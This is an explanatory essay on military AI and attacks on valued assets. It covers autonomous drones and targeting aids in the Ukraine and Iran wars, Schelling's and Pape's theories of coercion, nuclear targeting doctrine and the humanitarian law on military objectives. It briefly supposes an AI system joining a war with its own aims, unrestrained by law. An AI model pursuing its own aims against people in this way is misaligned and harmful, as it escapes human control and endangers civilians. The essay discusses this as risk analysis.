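# Military AI, attacks on what people value, and the risk to human survival

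## The question, and what military AI does today

Military AI is the software that armed forces use to steer weapons, recognise objects in camera images, propose targets and plan operations. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where drones cause roughly 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties, according to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College. A person still usually picks the target, but both sides are working to change that. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within the next few years.

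If machines do come to do most of the fighting, what happens to the power stations, factories, monuments and data centres around them? The machines might fight one another and leave the rest alone. Or, with few soldiers left within reach, the things people depend on to live might become the targets most worth hitting. If the damage went far enough, humanity might not survive. The outcome depends largely on who or what picks the targets.

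### Who picks the target

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy gives nearly the same definition in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). In the same article, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde notes that an anti-personnel mine already fits, since it explodes when someone steps on it. Rickli considers it new that a weapon can select a target nobody determined beforehand and adapt to its surroundings on the way. This makes a large difference for buildings and infrastructure, because a drone with a camera can fly to a power station, which would never set off a mine.

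An AI decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human who formally decides. The best-known case is Lavender, which the Israeli army used to pick targets in Gaza. Gault (2026) reports in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* that Israeli forces did not thoroughly vet the lists of people to kill that Lavender generated. Laurent Gisel, a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told Gault that such systems create targets faster and that forces then attack them sooner, which leaves less room for human control. Gisel added that people tend to trust automated systems, especially when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as most soldiers in a war are. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen may contribute no more judgment to an attack than the operator of an autonomous weapon does.

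What a person has to do for an attack to go ahead is a better test than the label on the system. Under the tightest arrangement, which specialists call a human "in the loop", a person chooses each target, and nothing happens unless they act. Under a looser one, with a human "on the loop", the system selects a target and attacks it unless someone steps in, so an attack can go ahead simply because the supervisor is distracted or overloaded. Under the loosest, with a human "out of the loop", a person sets a category of target and an area before launch, such as fuel tanks in a certain district, and finds out afterwards what the weapon hit, or never finds out.

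A human who chooses a target category and an area still makes a decision that matters, but makes it before anyone has seen the particular object or the people standing next to it. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that the operators of a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 "selected a target category, not a victim."

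Governments have not agreed on which arrangement is good enough. France holds that a human must remain in the decision-making loop. The United States asks for "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive revised in 2023. Armed forces most want autonomy where jamming cuts the link between weapon and operator. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the directive still leaves some doubt about what counts as appropriate, especially in those conditions.

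### Three ways to lose a bridge

A valued asset is an economic, cultural or infrastructural object whose loss people would suffer from or mind, whatever its military use. Examples are a steelworks (economic), a cathedral (cultural) and a power station (infrastructural). A whole country may grieve when a cathedral burns, even though nobody goes hungry or cold as a result. When a power station stops, water pumps and hospitals can stop too, which may harm people who never knew they relied on it. Some assets fit more than one category. A data centre, for example, is a business and also part of the infrastructure that other businesses run on.

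A war can harm an asset in three ways, and the Crimean bridge, which joins Russia to the peninsula it annexed in 2014, can illustrate all of them. On 19 November 2026, *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) carried a headline saying the bridge had been hit again. This section considers the reasons an attacker could have for hitting it and leaves aside the actual reason for that strike.

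First, an attacker may wreck the bridge to coerce its owner. The government that built the bridge prizes it and people rely on it, so the loss, and the threat of more like it, may push the government to give in. Second, the bridge may have a military use. If trains carry fuel and ammunition across it to the front, an attacker will want to stop them, whether or not anyone in the capital cares about the bridge. Third, an attack on an air-defence battery on the shore or a patrol boat under the span may bring down a section of roadway. This is incidental harm, which armed forces also call collateral damage. It means civilian death, injury or damage from an attack that had another target.

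The damage to a bridge looks the same in each case, but what would end the attacks depends on why it was hit. A coercer has reason to stop when the owner concedes, or when it becomes clear that the owner never will. An attacker who wants to halt supplies will continue for as long as supplies move, and will target ferries if the army switches to them. If the bridge is hit only because it stands next to a battery, concessions won't protect it, but a more accurate weapon, a more careful attacker, or moving the battery can help.

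In practice, the motives mix. Most large bridges are dual-use objects, meaning that they serve both civilians and armed forces, and a general who orders a strike on one to stop ammunition trains may also welcome the shock it causes among civilians. Whether the law permits the strike is a separate question. The operator of an autonomous weapon may load the category "bridge" to coerce the enemy or to cut supply lines, and the weapon will fly the same way in either case. Examining the wreckage may show what the software could recognise, but not why the operator chose bridges.

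### What armies field in late 2026

The most common use of AI inside a weapon is to guide a small drone through the last stretch of its flight. A pilot steers the drone by its video picture and marks a vehicle. If the radio link fails close to the target, often because the enemy is jamming it, software on the drone keeps the marked vehicle in view and flies the rest of the way without help. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, states that until August 2026 machine vision had been used on a large scale only in this final stage, after an operator had chosen the target. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense above, even though nobody is flying it when it hits.

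Navigation is the other function that armies have handed to software on a large scale. Russian drones and cruise missiles can navigate without satellite signals by analysing images from an ordinary camera, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), by the technology outlet AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched camera images against stored pictures of the terrain in the 1980s, but the low price is new. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that the Russian guidance systems run on cheap, widely available parts such as the Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Ground robots are further behind. In early December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tested AI-based navigation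 for a ground robot on a combat mission, which the outlet describes as a world first.

Militaries also regularly use decision-support systems. Besides the Israeli case, Mako mentions AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine and in the American war against Iran. Mako also says that under current US practice, the software may detect, identify or rank targets, but a human makes the final decision to attack. Ukraine uses AI for many battlefield tasks, and in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a senior Ukrainian official expects the separate systems to merge into unified networks that speed up decisions. If that happens, proposing a target and attacking it will become less separate steps, because a network can pass a target from the software that found it to a drone already in the air.

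Both sides are still testing full autonomy. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has acknowledged that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no deaths from the Crimean tests as of late August. Most of the evidence on Russian weapons comes from Ukrainian officials and analysts, who have examined the wreckage but also have an interest in how the world sees these weapons.

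On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that, in Kryzhanivska's words, "use an autonomous guidance system". Kryzhanivska adds that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, but these statements do not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose what they hit. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, argues that Russia is using Ukrainian cities as a test range. Luzghin counts some 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Such drones work better at night, and Luzghin thinks Russia used them by day to calibrate AI-driven optical guidance and then judge the results from footage that residents post online. That is a guess about motive, though a reasonable one. Luzghin also thinks the raids serve to frighten the population, which would make them an act of coercion as well as a test.

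Lock-on and full autonomy require similar hardware, since both need a camera and a small computer. The main difference is that with full autonomy, software rather than a person marks the target. Mako points out that forces can add such abilities through a software update and spread them quickly across units. Counting an army's drones is therefore a poor way to estimate how many autonomous weapons it has, or could have next month.

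### The swarm near Bakhmut

On 25 August 2026, the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross called for urgent negotiations on autonomous weapons and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously (AsiaOne, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). By one account, machines were already doing so two years earlier.

An account made public on 10 June 2026 describes a test around the middle of 2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two heavily contested towns in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters to the front in what their developer calls "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked whatever they found. They sent back no video, so drones with human pilots later flew over to inspect the area. These found "a couple of soldiers,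 one truck," as relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

This account comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and supplies drone technology. He gave it to the magazine New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and said of the mode, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He sells drones, so he has an obvious interest in a story about how well they kill. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to, because Ukraine's official position is that it fields no such systems. The government's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, although other officials at the same event indicated that it was talking to defence companies about loosening them.

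The public evidence does not quite establish that the swarm killed anyone, though some later writing treats the deaths as settled. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, for instance, says the swarm killed "at least two combatants". The attacking drones left no footage, so the link between them and the bodies rests on Kokhanovskyy's account of what the second set of drones showed afterwards. Mako sees a general problem with weapons that operate without a data link. They may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check what they did and easy to deny it.

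Still, the story is technically plausible, and it would be odd for an embassy to host a speaker who was inventing a breach of his government's policy. Most likely, the test happened more or less as described, though the number of dead and how they died are uncertain. By the same account, it happened only once. One academic whom New Scientist consulted inferred that the test had shown that keeping humans in the loop was militarily more effective. That may be right, but an army could equally have held back for legal or diplomatic reasons, and the tests in Crimea suggest that Ukraine is still interested.

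### From a damaged power station to human survival

Ten quadcopters and a truck are a very long way from the end of humanity. To get from weapons like these to a threat to human survival by way of attacks on valued assets, all of the following claims have to hold, and arms control has to fail to break the sequence at any point:

1. Armed forces that use autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems will attack valued assets, or hit them incidentally, on a large scale, in spite of law and doctrine.
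2. AI makes this damage worse than it would otherwise be, because the systems select such assets more often or more quickly, or because cheap weapons can reach more of them.
3. Machine-versus-machine conflict, in which most of the forces on both sides are uncrewed and largely autonomous, does not draw the violence away from people and what they depend on.
4. The fighting escalates faster than leaders can stop it, and spreads to many countries or to far more destructive weapons.
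5. The losses add up to civilisational collapse, a lasting loss of the industry and institutions that sustain most people.
6. The survivors never recover and eventually die out, or something else kills them, so that the result is extinction, the death of all human beings.

The list assumes that humans start the war and set the machines' aims. If an AI system were a party to the conflict with its own aims, the first three claims would need restating, because neither the law nor the wish to have something left to govern would necessarily restrain it.

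## Attacking what an enemy values in order to coerce

Armies burned crops and held cities to ransom long before military AI existed. The best-known explanation of why they do this comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguishes two uses of military force. A country uses brute force when it takes or keeps something by overpowering whoever is in the way. It uses the power to hurt when it makes people suffer, or threatens to, so that they will give up something it could not easily take.

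### Why the hostage has to be alive

Brute force depends on the enemy's strength, and the enemy's wishes hardly matter. An army can seize a port without knowing what anyone thinks of it. Hurting people, by contrast, gains nothing directly. Cutting off a city's power does not move the front line, so it helps the attacker only if someone changes course to avoid more damage.

Coercing an enemy by attacking what it values requires a good deal of understanding between the two sides. In Schelling's account, the attacker has to know what the other side treasures. The other side has to know what the attacker wants and believe that giving in will stop the damage, since people who expect to die whatever they do have no reason to comply. Giving in must also be less bad for the other side than the damage would be.

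A coercer has a reason to leave most of what the enemy values standing, because it can't threaten a power station it has already destroyed, at least until someone repairs it. Schelling's example is the American capture of Mexico City in 1847. The United States did little harm to the city and traded it for everything it wanted from the war. But people may not believe a threat until they have seen a demonstration, and an attacker can continue demonstration attacks for years.

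Whether an attack coerces a government also depends on who suffers from it. German bombs terrified Londoners in 1940, but Schelling points out that for Churchill's government they were mainly a cause of inefficiency, because frightened people came late to work or stayed away. A few casualties were not going to change the government's decisions. A modern cabinet with its own generators may likewise see a power cut mainly as a cause of inefficiency.

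Schelling thinks technology and geography, more than decency, kept this kind of violence secondary for most of the century before 1945. When powers were roughly equal, an army usually had to defeat the opposing army before it could do anything decisive to the people behind it. Conventional bombing did not quite change that in Europe. Germany's V-2 rocket could reach London, but it had no payload terrible enough to force a decision. Nuclear weapons let a government destroy a country without first defeating its forces.

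### Counterforce and countervalue

Nuclear planners divided possible targets into two kinds. Counterforce targeting means attacking the enemy's armed forces and weapons, above all its nuclear missiles and the command posts that control them. Countervalue targeting means attacking what the enemy values, such as cities and industry, to coerce or punish.

In June 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that even in a nuclear war the main targets should be military forces, so that the Soviet Union would have a strong reason to spare American cities. People called this the "no-cities strategy". Cities still mattered under this policy. An extract from Schelling's book in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) describes living cities "as assets, as hostages, as a means of influence over the enemy himself". McNamara also set a much blunter standard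 for the damage the United States had to be able to do in retaliation. *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting* (Payne, 2023) gives this as 30 percent of the Soviet population, half of Soviet industry and 150 cities. Payne considers this standard a relic, and notes that every administration since the mid-1970s has measured its forces by other standards.

The United States currently declares that it "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects", wording the Pentagon adopted in 2013 (Fetter and Glaser, 2022, *Legal, but Lethal*). The Biden administration's later guidance also does not rely on a countervalue approach, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024). But it calls for the ability to "hold at risk what adversaries value most". Defenders of the policy see no contradiction, because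 they think that rulers in Moscow and Beijing care most about their armed forces and their own grip on power. On that view, threatening to destroy a missile base can coerce those rulers because they value it.

The word "intentionally" still allows strikes on military targets that would kill many civilians. Acton (2023) points out in *Two Myths about Counterforce* that Russia's National Defence Control Centre is in central Moscow and that the headquarters of China's missile force is in north-west Beijing. A base for mobile missiles lies within 30 kilometres of the centre of Novosibirsk, a city of 1.6 million. Strikes on remote targets can also be deadly, because wind carries fallout. Acton cites an estimate that strikes on China's three desert silo fields could kill millions of people if they were told to shelter, and tens of millions if they were not. Most of the dead would be in Beijing,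 700 kilometres from the nearest silo.

Acton expects an all-out war to kill tens of millions of people directly in Russia or China, and possibly more than 100 million in China. Those totals assume that the United States would attack leaders and war industry as well as nuclear forces, though Acton thinks it would almost certainly avoid cities in the opening salvos. The totals show that a pledge about intention is a poor guide to how many people would die if restraint broke down, but not that every counterforce strike is as deadly as an attack on a city. The Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) contains a similar objection, that the counterforce-only doctrine is "a costly fiction".

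Fetter and Glaser go further and defend countervalue targeting. They argue that if each side can destroy the other whatever happens, hitting some of the enemy's missiles does not reduce the damage by much. Preparing to do so is still dangerous, in their view, because it gives both sides a reason to fire early in a crisis. They would prefer a range of small options, starting with a demonstration or an isolated industrial site, that leave the enemy plenty to lose. They also warn that an enemy might exploit the American pledge. It could hit a single oil refinery or one part of the power grid, see whether the United States retaliated only against military forces, and then try something larger.

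The argument is uncomfortable because it would have a government plan the deliberate killing of civilians in order to make that killing less likely. Acton instead proposes targeting conventional forces and war-supporting industry, but not nuclear forces, leaders or the population as such. That would avoid much of the pressure to shoot first, though large strikes on industry would still include targets in cities.

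In August 2026 the Pentagon was reviewing these plans. Elbridge Colby, the official in charge, reportedly wanted to put less weight on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible. He also reportedly wanted to give the president more options for regional nuclear strikes. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) welcomes the first change and opposes the second, partly because building more tactical weapons signals an intention to use them on enemy forces and industrial infrastructure.

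### Does punishment work?

No two nuclear-armed sides have fought a nuclear war, so that debate rests largely on reasoning. Conventional bombing has a long record, which the political scientist Robert Pape examines in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He distinguishes two ways to coerce. Punishment makes resistance painful, usually through attacks on cities or the civilian economy. Denial makes the enemy's military aim unattainable, so that further losses would be pointless. Denial still counts as coercion because the enemy could fight on but chooses not to.

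In *Hammer and Anvil*, a 2022 restatement of the theory, Pape counts 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. He studied five in depth: Japan, Germany, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. For each, he asked whether the target accepted the attacker's demands and how much bombing contributed compared with ground or naval pressure. When coercion worked, denial was usually the reason. Punishment was "rarely, if ever, effective". Pape estimates that even denial usually takes nearly as long and costs nearly as much as fighting to the finish.

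Pape's clearest comparison is between two American bombing campaigns in Vietnam. From 1965 to 1968, American aircraft bombed military and industrial targets across North Vietnam and gained nothing. In 1972, a similar campaign helped bring the North to the negotiating table, although it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage. Pape argues that the later campaign was more effective because the North had switched from guerrilla warfare, which needs few supplies, to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop. If civilian deaths and economic damage had brought the North to negotiate, the earlier campaign should have worked better.

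Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) statistically analyzes every attempt to coerce with air power between 1917 and 1999. By their count, as reported in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), 19 of 53 attempts succeeded, or 36 percent. Coercion worked more often when the target's military was more vulnerable, but greater civilian vulnerability made no difference to the chances of success.

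The critics have a fair point about what counts as success. Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*, note that Pape credits bombing only if the enemy gives in well before complete defeat. The bombing of Germany therefore counts as a failure, because Allied armies had to fight all the way to Berlin, even if the bombing made that fight much easier. They cite the historian Adam Tooze, who found that attacks on the German economy and transport after September 1944 had "devastating" and "immediate" effects on the war machine. Pape's rule makes sense for judging whether bombing can persuade a government to concede, but a general deciding whether to bomb railways needs a different rule.

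Denial and punishment can also overlap. In 1991 American planners attacked Iraq's electricity mainly to disable air defences and communications, but they also hoped to affect civilians. The planners differ on whether this was denial or punishment. John Warden, a retired air force colonel, objected that Pape gave too little credit to attacks on leadership and that many wars are about more than territory.

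Kosovo in 1999 is the hardest case for Pape. NATO's attacks on Serbian forces did little to stop the expulsion of Kosovar Albanians. The Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, moved towards a deal only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia. Venable and Lukasik think the prospect of losing the country's infrastructure helped to persuade him, along with diplomatic and economic pressure. Pape concedes that this is the one case in a century in which punishment may have worked, but he thinks fear of an invasion explains it better. NATO had put over 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders, and the rate of attacks on new strategic targets was falling. Milosevic faced the bombing and the threat of invasion at about the same time, so we cannot separate their effects using this case alone.

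Even if Kosovo counts fully against Pape, it is only one success for punishment against many failures. Venable and Lukasik accept that bombing civilians to make them turn on their government is unlikely to work. They instead defend bombing an economy to weaken an army, which is a form of denial.

### Power stations, refineries and gas plants

On 10 October 2022 Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukraine's power grid. President Vladimir Putin called the first strikes retaliation for an explosion on the Crimean bridge two days earlier. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had destroyed 30 percent of Ukraine's power stations in just over a week, and in November he said that more than 10 million people had no electricity. In spring 2024 Russia concentrated another wave of strikes on generating plants, which take longer to replace than most grid equipment. That June, Zelensky said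 Ukraine had lost 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of what it had needed at the previous winter's peak. He was asking for air defences at the time and may have overstated the damage, but Ukraine did have rolling blackouts.

By April 2024 Putin's explanation had shifted. He said the strikes answered Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy sites and also weakened Ukraine's arms industry. The first reason belongs to punishment and the second to denial. Ukraine was still fighting more than four years after the campaign began. That fits Pape's finding, although nobody can know how much harder Ukraine would have fought or bargained without the power cuts.

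Ukraine has run its own campaign against Russian oil refineries since early 2024, mostly with long-range drones. That April a NATO official estimated that the strikes might have disrupted more than 15 percent of Russia's refining capacity. Refineries can often restart within weeks, so this figure does not measure permanent losses. Ukrainian officials say that refineries fuel the Russian army and that oil pays for the war, and Zelensky has called the refinery fires the sanctions that work fastest. The strikes are a slow way to deny the army fuel, because Russia makes far more diesel than it uses at home and the army can take its share before motorists get theirs. Motorists therefore face queues at petrol stations well before the army runs short, and the campaign may feel like punishment to Russians whatever its planners intended.

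Each side could hurt the other, but that did not protect its own power stations or refineries. "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not," Schelling wrote. The two campaigns did briefly produce a bargain. In March 2025, under American pressure, both governments agreed to stop hitting energy sites for 30 days, but each soon accused the other of breaking the deal. The agreement covered only these strikes and did not address the dispute over territory.

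The 2026 war between the United States and Iran included a threat closer to Schelling's model. In March, President Donald Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, within 48 hours. Iran said it would respond by attacking energy and desalination plants around the Gulf. Trump postponed the deadline more than once, and a ceasefire came in early April before he had carried out the threat. As Schelling would advise, the demand was specific and most of what Trump threatened to destroy was still intact. But weeks of bombing had already hit Iran's forces and leaders, so the ceasefire is weak evidence that the threat to the power plants worked.

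After Israel bombed Iran's South Pars gas field in March, Iran fired missiles at Ras Laffan, the centre of Qatar's gas industry, and called it retaliation, although Qatar had not bombed anyone. QatarEnergy, the state company, put the damage at 17 percent of the country's capacity to export liquefied gas. Attempts to coerce one government can easily lead to attacks on another country's assets, especially when many states depend on the same fuel.

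Attacking some targets may also harm the attacker more than it helps. In *A Case for Military Proportionality*, Sokolski (2025) argues that strikes on nuclear plants and other hazardous civilian sites often work against the attacker's own war aims, apart from any legal or moral objections.

### Destroying culture

Cultural sites can also serve as hostages, which an enemy can save by complying. Schelling quotes Herodotus on the Persian envoys who promised not to burn the Ionian cities' houses and temples if the cities changed sides. In January 2020 Trump threatened to strike 52 Iranian sites, some of them important to Iranian culture, if Iran attacked Americans.

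In many attacks on culture, the victim cannot stop the destruction by conceding. Bosnian Serb forces shelled the national library in Sarajevo in August 1992, and most of its books burned. Islamic State captured the Syrian city of Palmyra in May 2015 and blew up two of its ancient temples that August, when it already controlled the site. It was not using the temples to extract a concession. Attackers of this kind want the destruction itself, because it removes the evidence that a people or a faith belongs in a place.

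Attacks meant to erase an identity are harder to stop than attacks meant to coerce. A coercer loses leverage by destroying what it threatens, so self-interest sets some limit to the damage. An attacker who wants to erase an identity has no such reason to leave anything standing, and victory may give that attacker more time and better access. Pape's evidence on whether punishment brings surrender is not relevant here, because surrender would not protect a library from this kind of attacker.

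### What cheap drones change

Coercing an enemy by attacking what it values does not require AI. General Sherman marched through Georgia in 1864 to make war unbearable for Southerners, and British aircraft bombed Arabian tribes in the 1920s and 1930s to make them submit. A government that programs a drone with "power station" as a target category has made the same kind of political decision.

Drones make that decision cheaper to carry out. Al-Monitor notes that both the Ukrainian and Iranian wars have seen wide use of drones, and a long-range drone can reach a refinery hundreds of kilometres behind an undefeated army. Transformers and distillation columns are fragile, expensive and slow to replace, so accurate camera guidance can make up for a drone's small warhead. This greatly lowers the obstacle that Schelling thought had held coercion back in earlier wars, and an attacker does not need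 a nuclear weapon to overcome it for this kind of target.

Cheaper attacks are not necessarily better at coercing an enemy. Pape argues that precision weapons have not made destroying economic targets any more coercive, because large numbers of unguided bombs could already destroy them. He thinks precision helped mainly against small military targets such as tanks and command posts. If the same is true of drones, more governments, including poor ones, will be able to afford long campaigns of punishment that still do not bring surrender, which may be worse for the people under attack than a quick and successful threat.

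Autonomy could also make it harder for a coercer to keep its side of the bargain, which is to stop attacking when the victim gives in. A commander can hold back the next salvo but cannot recall a drone that is flying without a radio link. If that drone strikes an hour after the victim concedes, the attack may look like bad faith.

In a discussion of two drivers who want the same stretch of road, Schelling wrote that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." Damage does not matter to the vehicle itself, so the threat has to reach its owner. If an army replaces its soldiers with machines, its enemy has fewer people to hurt at the front. An enemy that wants to coerce the army's side will have to find something else that side values.

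## When law and doctrine permit an attack on a valued asset

Whether the laws of war permit an attack on a power station depends mainly on what the station does for the enemy's armed forces. An object does not become a lawful target because people value it, or because losing it might frighten them into giving in.

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but the core rules on choosing targets also bind them as customary law, the practices that states follow because they accept them as legally required. Gisel, the Red Cross lawyer, told Gault that humanitarian law applies to future weapons as well as current ones.

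An attack is lawful only if the target is a military objective, the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and the attacker takes precautions to limit that harm. If the target is not a military objective, the attack is unlawful however few people it would hurt.

### What makes a power station a military objective

A military objective is an object that armed forces may lawfully attack. Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, it must contribute effectively to military action, and its destruction must give a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Anything else is a civilian object. When in doubt about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school or a house, attackers must presume that it is civilian.

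An object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, even when idle. A bridge may qualify by location if destroying it would cut off enemy troops. Use means what the object does now, and purpose means what the enemy intends to do with it later. According to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a power station has no inherent military character, so it usually qualifies only while it supports the enemy's forces, or when there is reliable evidence that it soon will. The mere possibility of military use is not enough, since an army could convert almost any building.

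Under the law, a dual-use object is either a military objective or a civilian object. If a power station supplies a military command post, it is a military objective even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. The loss of power to those homes counts later, when the attacker weighs the harm to civilians.

In July 2026 Ukrainian drones reportedly struck two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, and killed eight workers. Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones and navigation equipment. They were probably lawful targets if they regularly passed such parts to the military, but not if they merely stocked electronics that the army might one day buy. An attacker has to judge each warehouse separately, and can't declare a whole "energy sector" or transport network a military objective.

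The same applies within a single site, so in a fuel depot only the tanks that hold military fuel are targets. But most lawyers treat a building as one object, so drone parts in one corner of a warehouse make the whole warehouse a target. A minority would still protect the rest of the building if the attacker can hit that corner alone. Small, accurate drones make such a strike more practical, which strengthens the minority's case.

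The advantage from an attack must also be military, so putting pressure on a government to give up the fight does not count. The law therefore permits what Pape calls denial but not what he calls punishment. But in one ruling, the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia wrote that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Just Security objects that this makes the word "military" meaningless. The objection seems right, because the commission's reasoning would let an attacker justify almost any strike on a city.

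The Protocol bans violence whose primary purpose is to terrorise civilians. But a government that wants to frighten the public can often choose a target that also serves the military, such as a refinery that fuels the army, and outsiders can seldom prove what the primary purpose was.

By July 2026 the April ceasefire between the United States and Iran had collapsed, and American strikes were hitting Iranian bridges, railways and energy sites. Trump threatened to destroy one bridge or power plant each time Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz, regardless of what that target contributed to Iran's forces. Just Security treats this as a threat of reprisal, meaning an otherwise unlawful act intended to make an enemy stop its own violations. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids reprisals against civilian objects. The United States disputes that customary law also forbids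 them, but even under customary law only the victim of a violation may retaliate, after a warning and once other means have failed. By Just Security's analysis, the United States was not the victim, so each target would have to qualify as a military objective.

### Oil, cash and "war-sustaining" objects

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether armed forces may lawfully attack an asset, such as oil for export, that helps the enemy's military only by earning money for it. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual extends the definition of military objectives to objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". American lawyers have traced this view to the Civil War, when the Union destroyed cotton whose sale paid for Confederate weapons. Goodman (2017), in *The Obama Administration and Targeting “War-Sustaining” Objects in Noninternational Armed Conflict*,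 warns that this precedent may be weak, because the cotton cases concerned the confiscation and destruction of property, not the definition of a military target.

The United States acted on its view against Islamic State, which drew much of its income from oil. From late 2015 American aircraft bombed the group's oil installations and tanker trucks, sometimes dropping leaflets first to warn the drivers. In January 2016 they bombed a building in Mosul where the group stored cash. Commanders were reportedly willing to accept up to 50 civilian casualties in that strike because they considered the target so important. The first estimate was that the strike killed five to seven people.

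Many international lawyers had long considered such targets unlawful to attack. Goodman thinks they had overlooked some of the best evidence for the American position, and he would rather they work on the limits of that position. France, Russia and Britain also struck the group's oil sites.

Most states and commentators still reject the American reading, according to Just Security. Revenue contributes to the fighting only through markets, budgets and procurement decisions, and almost any productive business helps fund a war. Under their narrower reading, an attacker may hit a refinery that fuels the army but not an export terminal that only earns money.

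The two sides may be closer than they appear. Casey Biggerstaff, an army officer who teaches at West Point, argues in *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that the United States still applies both parts of the ordinary definition and looks for a traceable link to military operations. Biggerstaff cites a former Pentagon general counsel who accepts that each extra step between an object and the fighting makes a definite military advantage less likely.

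American restraint at Kharg Island in the 2026 war fits this account. US forces bombed mine and missile stores on the island, which handles about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports, but spared the oil installations. Just Security's *Targeting Enemy Logistics* describes this as consistent with earlier American practice, although fear of the effect on oil prices could explain it equally well.

Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil is harder to judge. Ukraine's UN ambassador said the Moscow refinery, which Ukrainian drones hit in June 2026, makes fuel for tanks and combat aircraft. If so, it is a lawful target on either reading. It is less clear that the export ports are lawful targets. The head of Ukraine's security service says oil provides around 90 percent of Russia's defence budget, and Biggerstaff thinks such heavy dependence makes it easier to show that a particular port pays for the fighting.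 A critic would reply that the port still contributes only money. Biggerstaff thinks these cases are too close to decide on public information.

A long campaign can also make more targets lawful. As Ukraine destroys the refineries that supply the Russian army, the army will need refineries that used to serve motorists. Biggerstaff argues that these may then qualify as lawful targets by purpose, even before the army takes any of their fuel.

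### Water, dams and monuments

Some objects have additional protection that can continue after they become military objectives. Article 54 protects what civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock and drinking-water installations. Armed forces may not destroy these to deny people food or water. They may attack such objects if the objects feed only enemy troops or directly support military action in another way. An attack on an object that supports military action in another way is still unlawful if it can be expected to leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move. The United States accepts the ban on starving civilians but does not regard every part of the article as customary law.

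In 2026 Iran attacked desalination plants in Kuwait, which gets about 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination. Article 54 clearly covers such plants. It does not mention power stations, although a waterworks can't pump without electricity. The article's list only gives examples, so a lawyer could argue that it covers power stations too. But an attacker who attacks a power station to stop an arms factory does not have the purpose the article forbids.

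Article 56 of Additional Protocol I covers dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. Even when one of these is a military objective, armed forces may not attack it if the attack might release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear station loses this protection only if its electricity regularly, significantly and directly supports military operations, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The article does not cover uranium enrichment plants, refineries or chemical works. States outside the Protocol have a looser duty under customary law to take particular care.

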